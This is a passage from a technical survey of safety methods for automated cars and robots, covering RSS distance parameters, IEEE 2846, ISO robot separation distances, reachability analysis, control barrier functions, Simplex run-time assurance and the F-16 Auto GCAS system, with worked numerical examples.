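No calculation can determine which combination of values is right, because that depends on how many crashes people will accept to keep traffic moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. They would allow different ones for wet or icy roads and for automated cars, which usually react faster than people. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* would give manufacturers a larger say by leaving the choice to discussions between industry and standards bodies, probably with regulators as facilitators.

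### What IEEE 2846 standardises

The engineering association IEEE took up part of this task in its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. The standard describes common driving situations and lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in each. For a car following another, the list contains the front car's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it includes the pedestrian's maximum speed, response time and how quickly they can change direction. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

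The standard lists the quantities but doesn't set their values. In the worked example, a developer who assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² gets a minimum distance of 28 m, and one who assumes 10 m/s² gets 48 m. Both have considered the assumption that the standard requires. The slides call IEEE 2846 the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk, which is true at most in the sense that it identifies the choices developers have to make.

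IEEE found only two precedents in regulation. A German rule lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure is the weaker precedent because it concerns the automated car's own braking.

In the 30 documents the working group reviewed, pedestrians on crosswalks averaged up to 1.9 m/s, one study recorded a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed was 12.4 m/s. Someone who steps out from behind a van 2 m from the car's path reaches that path in about 1 second at 1.9 m/s and in 0.16 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car that allowed for pedestrians moving at 12.4 m/s could hardly drive past a parked van.

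IEEE (2024) has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and check values for these assumptions. According to IEEE's working group page, neither document guarantees that the whole system is safe, and IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

### Robots that work near people

Industrial robots that share a workspace with people use a similar calculation, but their standard does specify a number for human behaviour. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces the standard's history. The 2011 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, did not cover such shared work, which the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 addressed in 2016. The new edition of the standard's second part (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of that specification and puts the separation distance in a mandatory annex.

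The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that the standard permits between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it stops. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s, a normal walking pace.

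*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works through an example with the UR10e robot arm. The arm takes 4 milliseconds to react and another 100 milliseconds to stop, during which the person covers 0.17 m. The arm moves 0.02 m at 5 m/s while it reacts and another 0.05 m while it stops. The total is 0.236 m before adding C and Z_d. This looks too small, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 0.25 m, not 0.05 m, which would bring the total to 0.44 m.

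As in RSS, the distance depends on reaction, stopping and an assumption about the other party's behaviour. Unlike the RSS formula, the robot formula includes terms for sensor errors and subtracts nothing, because it assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot. The distance would still be too short if someone ran at the robot. That risk is easier to accept in a factory, where, as ISO notes, the public is kept out and the people present are working adults.

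Slower computing also increases the safe distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses that reaction times must include the longest time the software could take. If image processing can take an extra 0.1 seconds, a person covers another 0.16 m in that time, and an arm moving at 1 m/s another 0.1 m.

Large distances make these robots inefficient, because the robots slow down or stop whenever anything comes near. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest using thermal cameras to tell people from delivery vehicles, so that the robot can keep a smaller distance from vehicles, since hitting one would cost only money. They also cite an experiment in which adjusting the safety zones to the speeds of the robot and the person cut the time for a sorting task by 10 percent.

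### Blame and harm

The main objection to RSS is that a car can still crash without being to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car "is not responsible". A slower car would have been less likely to hurt the pedestrian, but RSS does not require the car to slow down.

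On a motorway, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. If it kept that far behind the car in front, it could stop for a stationary car hidden ahead of them both. The paper rejects this distance as too defensive because people commonly drive closer together. At a closer distance, however, the following car hits the stationary one if the car in front swerves at the last moment and the next lane is occupied. The paper accepts that nobody may be clearly responsible for such a crash.

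Defenders of RSS reply that the fifth rule still requires the car to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault. Mobileye adds that a car should brake moderately when another cuts in too close, and that the model is stricter with the automated car than people would be. For example, under the model, a car with right of way can bear all the blame if it fails to brake for a car already in the junction, though most people would also blame the other driver.

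These replies answer the charge that an RSS car would simply drive into anyone who broke the rules, but they address the case of the pedestrian at the red light less well. The fifth rule applies only once the danger has appeared and only if the car can still avoid a collision, which depends largely on how fast it was already going.

In the earlier inequality for conditional guarantees, the proof reduces the stated rate r to zero, but it does not establish how often the assumptions fail or the limits are not in force. Hasuo accepts that zero accidents is unrealistic because other drivers will not always follow the rules.

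The available evidence also concerns blame more than harm. Mobileye applied RSS to 37 types of pre-crash situation, which cover about 99.4 percent of light-vehicle crashes in a US database from 2004, to show that the model assigns responsibility as a person would. The company itself judged what a person would say. Mobileye also believes that RSS cars would be responsible for accidents 1,000 times less often than human drivers. Even if that is right, it leaves out injuries from crashes for which other people are responsible.

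A clear definition of responsibility is still useful. Hasuo argues that manufacturers are reluctant to deploy automated cars partly because they can't tell what they will be liable for. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses RSS to assign responsibility in simulated collisions with pedestrians, which can help developers find the collisions that reveal a fault in the car. But courts may not adopt the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the duty of care changes over time and that courts clarify it case by case.

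Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) object in *Algorithmic Ethics* that an RSS car has no duty to prevent a crash between two other cars, because it considers each one separately. If the RSS car brakes repeatedly for no good reason, the car behind may have to brake repeatedly too, and a third car may run into the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use deontic logic, the logic of obligations, to show that RSS allows a car to help bring about such a crash. The objection seems sound, and it is hard to answer without giving up the separate calculations that keep RSS simple.

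They also leave out the rules on visibility and avoidable crashes, which they consider too vague to formalise. That is a fair criticism of the one-sentence versions, but the 2017 paper defines both rules mathematically.

### Errors in measurement and changes in the road

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) emphasises that the formula needs correct measurements. The simplest way to allow for sensor error is to assume the worst values within its range. If the measured gap can be wrong by 2 m and the front car's measured speed by 1 m/s, the car should subtract 2 m from the gap and assume that the front car is doing 19 m/s. In the worked example, the measured gap then has to be nearly 48 m. This protects only against small errors. It doesn't help if the sensors miss the front car altogether, because there is then no measured gap to correct.

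Braking capacity is harder to measure than speed, because the car can't test its brakes on road it hasn't reached. If it drives onto a wet patch and b_r falls from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 43 m to 62 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe in this way even when every vehicle is following RSS. It proposes a new equation for some situations that the original equation did not cover.

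Slopes have a similar effect. On a 5 percent descent, gravity reduces each car's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the minimum distance to about 50 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* cites an extension of RSS to slopes and varying road conditions.

*Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) surveys the many revisions of RSS, including ways to deal with uncertain perception. Some approaches use the probability of a violation, so the developer first needs an accepted level of risk.

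### Traffic flow and values from real driving

Extra margins bring back the problem of obstruction. In the table, removing the assumed limit of 8 m/s² on the front car's braking reduces lane capacity by a third. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a gap of 68 m, and after each cut-in the car has to drop back again.

*Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a variant of RSS for driver assistance that brakes mildly on behalf of human drivers, and argues that this could eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow. The guarantee requires all road users to comply, but the proposal would also let drivers who want full control switch the system off.

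A more modest approach is to choose the parameters from recordings of real driving. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes several attempts. Gassmann and colleagues used HighD, a set of recordings from German motorways, to select lengthways and sideways parameters. Another group calibrated RSS for cars that cut in with very little time to spare. Some variants make cars more cautious. A strategy designed to tolerate human error keeps an extra gap and prepares for moderate braking, and the RSS+ extension may make cars too defensive.

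Such calibration is needed because the published values differ a good deal. Hasuo quotes a response time of 0.3 seconds as an example, while *SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts how other road users will move, uses 0.8 seconds on motorways. With the other values from the worked example, the minimum distance is 36 m at 0.3 seconds and 55 m at 0.8 seconds.

Recordings show how people usually drive, but b_f depends mostly on emergency braking, which is rare, so even a large set may contain few examples. Someone also has to decide how much of the recorded behaviour the limit should cover. If it covers 99.9 percent of hard stops, one in a thousand will still break the assumption.

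SafeCast estimates nearby road users' acceleration and braking limits from their recent movements, to avoid the excessive caution of fixed values. This makes sense for prediction, since lorries and sports cars behave differently. It is riskier as a basis for a safety limit, because a driver who has braked gently for the last ten seconds may still brake as hard as the car allows when a child runs into the road.

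## Computing the states from which a system can always stay safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could work out the minimum distance in RSS by hand because they had only two cars and one manoeuvre to consider. Control engineers have methods that apply to any machine whose motion they can describe with equations.

### Safe states and lost ones

The state of a robot driving straight towards a wall consists of two numbers, its distance d from the wall and its speed v. A rule that only forbids touching the wall allows every state in which d is above zero. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call these states the constraint set in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They point out that it includes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, even though the driver can no longer prevent a crash.

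If the robot can brake at up to b = 2 m/s², it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop from speed v. At a distance d from the wall, the highest speed from which it can still stop is therefore √(2bd), which is about 6.3 m/s at 10 m. If it is moving at 7 m/s there, it will hit the wall at 3 m/s even if it brakes fully from that point.

A safe set excludes such states. It is defined by invariance, which means that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in the set. For the robot, the largest invariant set consists of the states in which d is at least v²/2b. If the robot is on the boundary of this set and brakes fully, it stays on the boundary until it stops just at the wall.

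The set of states from which a machine can always stay safe depends on what the machine can do. Weaker brakes, for example, make the set smaller. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its escape maneuver must end in a flight pattern it can sustain, such as circling in clear airspace.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe under the worst possible disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game in which one player chooses the controls to avoid failure and the other chooses the disturbance, such as wind or the movements of another aircraft, to cause failure. The second player can respond at every instant to the first player's choice. Real wind does not react to steering, but the game lets the disturbance respond because the analysis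 has to cover the worst possible gust for every steering command.

Let c(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with negative values for states that have already failed. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance that will occur between time t and the end of the period if both players play as well as they can. The calculation starts at the end, where V equals c, and works backwards in small steps of length δ:

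V(x, t − δ) = min{ c(x), V(x, t) + δ · max_u min_w ∇V(x, t)·f(x, u, w) }.

Here u is the control, w is the disturbance, f is the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the slope of V. The second expression in the braces is the value the system can guarantee by moving one step from x. Taking the minimum with c(x) prevents a good position later from cancelling out a collision now. Once further steps no longer change V, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

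For the robot, c is d. After the first few steps, V is negative only for states very close to the wall. The negative region then spreads until its edge lies at d = v²/2b. If a disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to 0.5 m/s², the calculation applies the full reduction at all times, and a robot at 4 m/s needs 5.3 m to stop instead of 4 m. The method also yields a controller, because the u that attains the maximum in each state is the best evasive action there.

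The drawback is that the computer has to store V for every point on a grid, and the grid grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, the example of the robot and the wall, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points. A system with four variables needs 100 million, and one with six needs a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller parts, which made it possible to handle quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

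In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) used the method to guide a four-legged robot through an obstacle course with poles, a slope, an overhang and slippery ground. They described the robot by only four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The calculation took about 7 hours on a grid of just under a million points. At the same rate, it would have taken 12 days with a fifth variable of 40 grid points. Once the robot was walking, it needed only about a millisecond to look up each action.

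The assumed disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s had to cover everything the four variables left out, such as the legs and any slipping. In 100 simulated runs without added disturbance, the robot never hit an obstacle. With added disturbances of 0.4 m/s, 81 percent of the runs that reached the goal were free of collisions, compared with 48 percent for the best of three other planners. The added disturbance was below the assumed limit, but the errors of the simplified model could push the total above it. The collisions were about 5 cm deep on average, which is within the error of a grid with 10 cm spacing.

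The real robot had no collisions in 10 trials, even though people pushed it and tried to hold it back. With so few trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The robot was also given the obstacles' positions in advance, and motion-capture cameras tracked its own position.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the grid with a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set if and only if h never decreases when h is zero. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is far too strict because a robot heading for a wall would have to brake fully at any distance from it.

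The modern condition is

ḣ ≥ −α·h(x),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. (Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of h.) The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. At the fastest permitted rate, h falls like e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

A safety filter uses this condition to correct the main controller, the component that pursues the task. If the motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and the main controller proposes the command u₀, the filter solves

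minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

The result is the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Because the condition is linear in u, finding this command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve many times a second.

Suppose the robot is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. A suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/2b = 10 − 16/4 = 6 m,

which is the distance that would be left if the robot braked fully now. If a is its acceleration towards the wall, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate a, so

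ḣ = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b).

Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 × (0.5 × 6/4 − 1) = −0.5 m/s². If the main controller proposes +1 m/s², the filter replaces it with −0.5 m/s², while a proposal of −1 m/s² passes unchanged. When h reaches 0, the limit becomes a ≤ −b, which requires full braking. Because h is never negative inside the safe set, the filter never requires more braking there than the robot can produce.

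The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes:

| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 10 m and 4 m/s | Distance at which a robot at a steady 4 m/s must start to slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.25 m/s² | 20 m |
| 0.5 | −0.5 m/s² | 12 m |
| 1 | +1 m/s² | 8 m |
| 2 | +4 m/s² | 6 m |

In theory, all four values are equally safe. A low α makes the robot slow down long before it has to, which reduces permissiveness. A high α makes it brake late, so a small error in the measured distance matters more.

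### Barrier functions from an evasive manoeuvre

Few machines have a barrier function as simple as the robot's, but Ames and colleagues describe a general way to construct barrier functions. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, calculates what would happen if the system began it now, and uses the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre as h. If the robot's manoeuvre is full braking, this gives d − v²/2b again. The resulting set is safe because the manoeuvre always remains available, but the set may be smaller than necessary if a better manoeuvre exists.

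Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this approach on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Finding the slope of h would have taken too much computation, so they did without the quadratic program and blended two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_turn, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Far from the limits, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the turn takes over completely. The constant β determines how abruptly control shifts from the pilot to the turn.

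In September 2024, the team flew 14 tests over five flights in which a pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and never crossed the virtual boundary of its airspace. However, it exceeded its 4 g load limit by fractions of a g. The filter kept the commanded load within the limit, but the actuators overshot in a way that the simplified model did not include. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, which is generous for the load limit.

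When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit in the tests, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and the filter began to act well above the altitude floor. A different blend would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot. The model did not include wind, and the filter did not control airspeed, which dropped rapidly in some tests.

### Commands that switch between modes

Some controllers issue commands such as "accelerate" or "cruise" instead of a continuous signal. Engineers can model these systems as hybrid automata, which have several modes, equations of motion for each, and rules for switching between them. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) place an enforcer between the controller and the vehicle. The enforcer can suppress or delay a command, or insert one of its own.

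In one example, a car with a faulty cruise control must stay more than 10 m behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. The specification permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 m. The car starts 95 m behind at 36 km/h, and after 1 second the controller issues a command to accelerate. The enforcer delays the command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 m. When the gap shrinks below 100 m again at 5.22 seconds, the enforcer inserts a command to cruise. It suppresses another command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds.

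The controller issues a command only once a second. The enforcer inserted a command twice, and it would have been late both times if it could act only when the controller did. The average response time was 4.67 milliseconds per command. However, the example assumes that the car in front never changes speed, whereas RSS allows for the possibility that it brakes hard.

Sarwar and colleagues also state that enforcement is possible only if every state that does not yet violate the requirement has some action that leads to another such state. This is the invariance condition again. If the specification allows a state without such an action, the enforcer has no safe action to insert there. The method also works only for types of hybrid automata whose future states a computer can calculate.

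### What breaks the guarantee

All these proofs apply to a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. Suppose the model assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s², but on a dusty floor it can only manage 1.5. At 4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, the robot is on the edge of the calculated safe set, yet even with full braking it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

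One remedy is to add a margin for model errors to the barrier condition. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports simulations of a humanoid robot with such a margin. The robot's left hand went more than 5 cm into its torso and its feet more than 3 cm into each other when there was no barrier function. Neither happened with the barrier function and the margin. Because the comparison was with no barrier function at all, it doesn't show how much the margin contributed.

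Delay has a similar effect to weak brakes. If the robot on the edge of its safe set starts braking 0.2 seconds late, it travels 0.8 m before braking and hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s. Digital controllers also hold each command until they have calculated the next one, while the basic proof assumes continuous correction. The survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites variants that allow for delay and for control in discrete steps.

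A barrier function may also fail to account for the actuators' limits. For example, a designer might choose h = d. The rate of change of d does not depend directly on acceleration, so the designer must use a condition based on the second derivative. With its two constants set to 0.5, this condition treats a state as safe if v ≤ 0.5d and requires a ≤ 0.25d − v. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the robot meets the safety test, but the condition requires it to brake at 5 m/s². It can brake at only 2 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop.

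In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) saw this problem on real robots. They rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid and compared three filters. The first applied the barrier condition only to the present moment, the second planned several steps ahead, and the third passed the planned command through the first filter. All three used a model in which the robot can change its velocity instantly. The table shows how often the robot avoided being hit.

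| Test | Present moment only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.0 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1.0 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The first filter tended to make the robot back away from a ball when it should have stepped aside, so a fast ball caught up with it. The planner chose better movements but updated them too slowly. Combining the two helped a great deal, but balls still hit the robot in a fifth of the three-ball trials.

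The filter also needs the locations of obstacles. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated h from a map that the robot built with laser scanners. When a ball rolled through the scene, the simplest mapping method marked only 11 percent of the occupied area. Their method, which smooths the data over space and time, marked 98 percent.

Finally, constraints can conflict, because the overlap of two invariant safe sets need not be invariant. If a vehicle is approaching the robot from behind, one barrier function may require an acceleration of at most −0.5 m/s² to avoid the wall, and another may require at least 0 to avoid the vehicle. No command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

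One solution is to combine the constraints before computing the safe set. Singletary and colleagues used the smallest individual margin as the overall margin, and a single manoeuvre that respected both the altitude limits and the airspace boundary. Another is to allow small violations at a penalty, so that the program can always be solved. One of the rival planners in the experiment by Borquez and colleagues did this, and with disturbances of 0.4 m/s, only 44 percent of its runs to the goal were free of collisions.

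### Accepting a small probability of violation

Worst-case analysis needs a limit on the disturbance. If a gust of any strength is possible, however unlikely, there may be no safe set at all. An alternative is to look for the states from which the system can stay safe for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The calculation again works backwards. Let P₀(x) be 1 if x satisfies the constraints and 0 if it does not. Then

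Pₖ(x) = P₀(x) · max_u E[Pₖ₋₁(x′)],

where x′ is the next state, which depends partly on chance, and E is the average over its possible values. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cites a 2008 paper on probabilistic reachability for hybrid systems that move in steps. The calculation still needs a grid, so its cost grows with the number of variables in the same way.

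Suppose the robot's braking varies from stop to stop, following a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². At 4 m/s, it needs 5.2 m to stop in 99 percent of cases and 5.8 m in 99.9 percent. As with the RSS parameters, someone must choose ε, because the calculation does not determine it.

The period that ε covers also matters. A filter that runs 50 times a second takes 30,000 steps in 10 minutes. If it allows a one-in-a-million chance of violation at each step, the total probability of a violation over those 10 minutes can be as high as 3 percent.

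Bansal and colleagues describe a mixture of the two approaches for a quadrotor that learns while it flies. The system estimates the disturbance from data and bases a worst-case analysis on that estimate. The safety controller takes over at the edge of the safe set or when new observations reduce confidence in the estimate. In an experiment, the quadrotor learned without crashing and backed away from a strong disturbance, even though the analysis treated it as a single point.

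### Learned barrier functions

A neural network can approximate the value function V without a grid, and the filter can then use the network as its barrier function. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) trains a network partly on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The equation alone is not enough because it also has useless solutions, such as any constant that is nowhere larger than c(x).

They therefore add examples of states with estimated values. For many robots, the best evasive command is nearly always extreme, such as full braking or full left, so a program can estimate a state's value by searching sequences of extreme commands. With 4 such commands and 20 steps there are about a trillion sequences, so for larger problems the program keeps only the most promising ones. Discarding a good sequence by mistake errs on the side of caution, because it makes the state seem less safe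 than it is. Looking too few steps ahead is more dangerous, because the program may miss a crash that comes just after the last step.

The network's output is c(x) minus a quantity that cannot be negative, so the network is guaranteed never to label a state safe if that state already violates the constraints. It may still label a lost state safe, such as that of the car two feet from the wall. Derajić and colleagues have no formal limit on the network's error, and they stress that it should be tested after training. In tests on 15 simulated systems, their method found large safe sets, including in cases where training on the equation alone gave very small ones or failed.

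*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot whose learned barrier function briefly fell below zero as it drove past pedestrians. A value below zero means that the robot has left the safe set, which in theory should never happen if it starts inside. There was no collision, because the designers had added a fixed clearance around the robot and the filter soon brought the value back above zero.

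Learning can also help with conflicting constraints. *CN-CBF* (2026) uses one learned barrier function for all obstacles, while the two baseline methods use a separate one for each. In a test with five moving obstacles, a small quadrotor avoided them all using the combined function but collided using either baseline. This was a single scenario, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

Learned functions are useful mainly because they can handle systems far too large for a grid. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies one to a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, for which a grid with only two points per variable would have about 69 billion points. The robot had to jump across a 25 cm gap. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let it complete the jump, since a robot that stays on the near side is safe. With a filter trained to preserve its ability to cross, land and remain safe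 afterwards, the robot succeeded much more often in 1,000 simulated attempts, and the real robot also made the jump.

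## Detecting a breach and falling back to a safer state

A safety filter adjusts the main controller's commands. A blunter method passes them through unchanged until the system is about to leave its envelope, then switches to a simpler backup controller. This method usually takes less computation, but the backup has to take over in time and bring the system to a state that is actually safe.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

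Lui Sha's Simplex architecture has three parts. The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. The backup controller may perform worse but is simple enough to verify. A decision module, which engineers must also verify, switches to the backup when the main controller's next command could lead to danger. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions its use in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars. One version puts the backup and the decision module on a separate chip from the main controller.

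Koopman pairs learned driving software with a separate monitor, an arrangement he calls doer/checker. Developers can concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker, provided nothing the doer does can defeat it.

In aviation, this approach is usually called run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe ASTM F3269 as the first standard from ASTM, a standards body, on run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft. The standard's architecture allows several recovery functions side by side, such as avoiding other aircraft, avoiding the ground and staying out of no-fly zones. An aircraft may need two of them at once. Some designs deal with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone while it climbs away from the ground. A single integrated function can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

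A backup controller is harder to build for a car than for an aircraft. According to *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2022), nobody has built a backup that can do everything a self-driving car must do without largely duplicating the main software. The paper proposes a safety layer that only has to bring the car to a safe state. The layer detects obstacles without classifying them, which a conventional, verifiable algorithm can do. The tests so far have been in simulation.

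*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. In designs of this kind, the backup computes an escape plan that starts from the state the next command would lead to. If a check shows that the plan is safe, the command goes ahead and the computer stores the plan. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Even a neural network can serve as the backup, because a plan that fails the check is never used. The check still depends on a correct model of the machine and its surroundings.

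### One cycle of the monitor

In the earlier example, a robot drives towards a wall with brakes that can slow it at 2 m/s². Its main controller is faulty and keeps accelerating it at 1 m/s². The decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. Another 0.3 seconds pass between a measurement and the moment the brakes take hold: 0.05 for the sensor, 0.05 for the computer and 0.2 for the brakes.

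At one check, the sensors measure a distance of 7 m to the wall and a speed of 4 m/s. If the module doesn't intervene now, it can next do so 0.1 seconds later, and the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after that. It therefore predicts the robot's state 0.4 seconds ahead, which is 5.3 m from the wall at 4.4 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 4.8 m, so the module leaves the main controller in control.

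At the next check, the wall is 6.6 m away and the speed is 4.1 m/s. By the same prediction, the robot would have 4.9 m of room but need 5.1 m to stop. The module switches to the backup, which brakes fully, and the robot stops about half a metre from the wall, as predicted at the previous check. The main controller is therefore allowed to continue only if the backup can still succeed should the next check fail.

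The module also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. The main controller may immediately accelerate again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller regains control only when the system is safe and stable.

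### The latest moment to switch

The timing condition follows from the same reasoning. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there. Suppose the module waits until the next check to switch to the backup, and let Δ be the longest possible time from the current check until the backup takes effect. The module may wait only if every state the system could reach under the main controller within Δ is recoverable.

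For the robot, the worst case is that it accelerates at a for the whole of Δ. It then covers vΔ + ½aΔ² before it brakes, and its speed has risen to v + aΔ. With braking deceleration b, the module may wait only if

d ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/2b.

These are the first three terms of the RSS distance, with a wall in place of the car in front. At 4 m/s, the robot needs 4 m if there is no delay, 6.5 m if Δ is 0.4 seconds and 10.75 m if it is 1 second.

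For more complicated machines, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut. The designer multiplies the greatest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step, and shrinks the recoverable region by that amount. In the example, the robot's spare distance, d − v²/2b, can shrink by at most 6.6 metres per second. Over 0.4 seconds that gives a margin of 2.64 metres, compared with 2.52 metres from the exact formula.

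A system that can choose between several escape manoeuvres can switch later, because it can wait until only one of them would still work. Hobbs and colleagues mention a system for avoiding mid-air collisions that considers nine such manoeuvres.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-documented success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. The main controller in these aircraft is a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. This can happen when a pilot is disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from high g-forces.

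On the F-16, the system's one escape manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The computer predicts the path of this manoeuvre from the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path would come within a margin of the ground, and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Pilots can therefore dive as steeply as they like, as long as the escape would still work.

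The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn it off.

In a 1995 study of how late the system should intervene, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance. The time remaining when the system acts must therefore fall between the minimum set by the timing condition and the maximum set by the pilots' tolerance. The system is practical because the gap between these limits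 is wide enough.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, rolled the aircraft level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student recovered consciousness during the manoeuvre, Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

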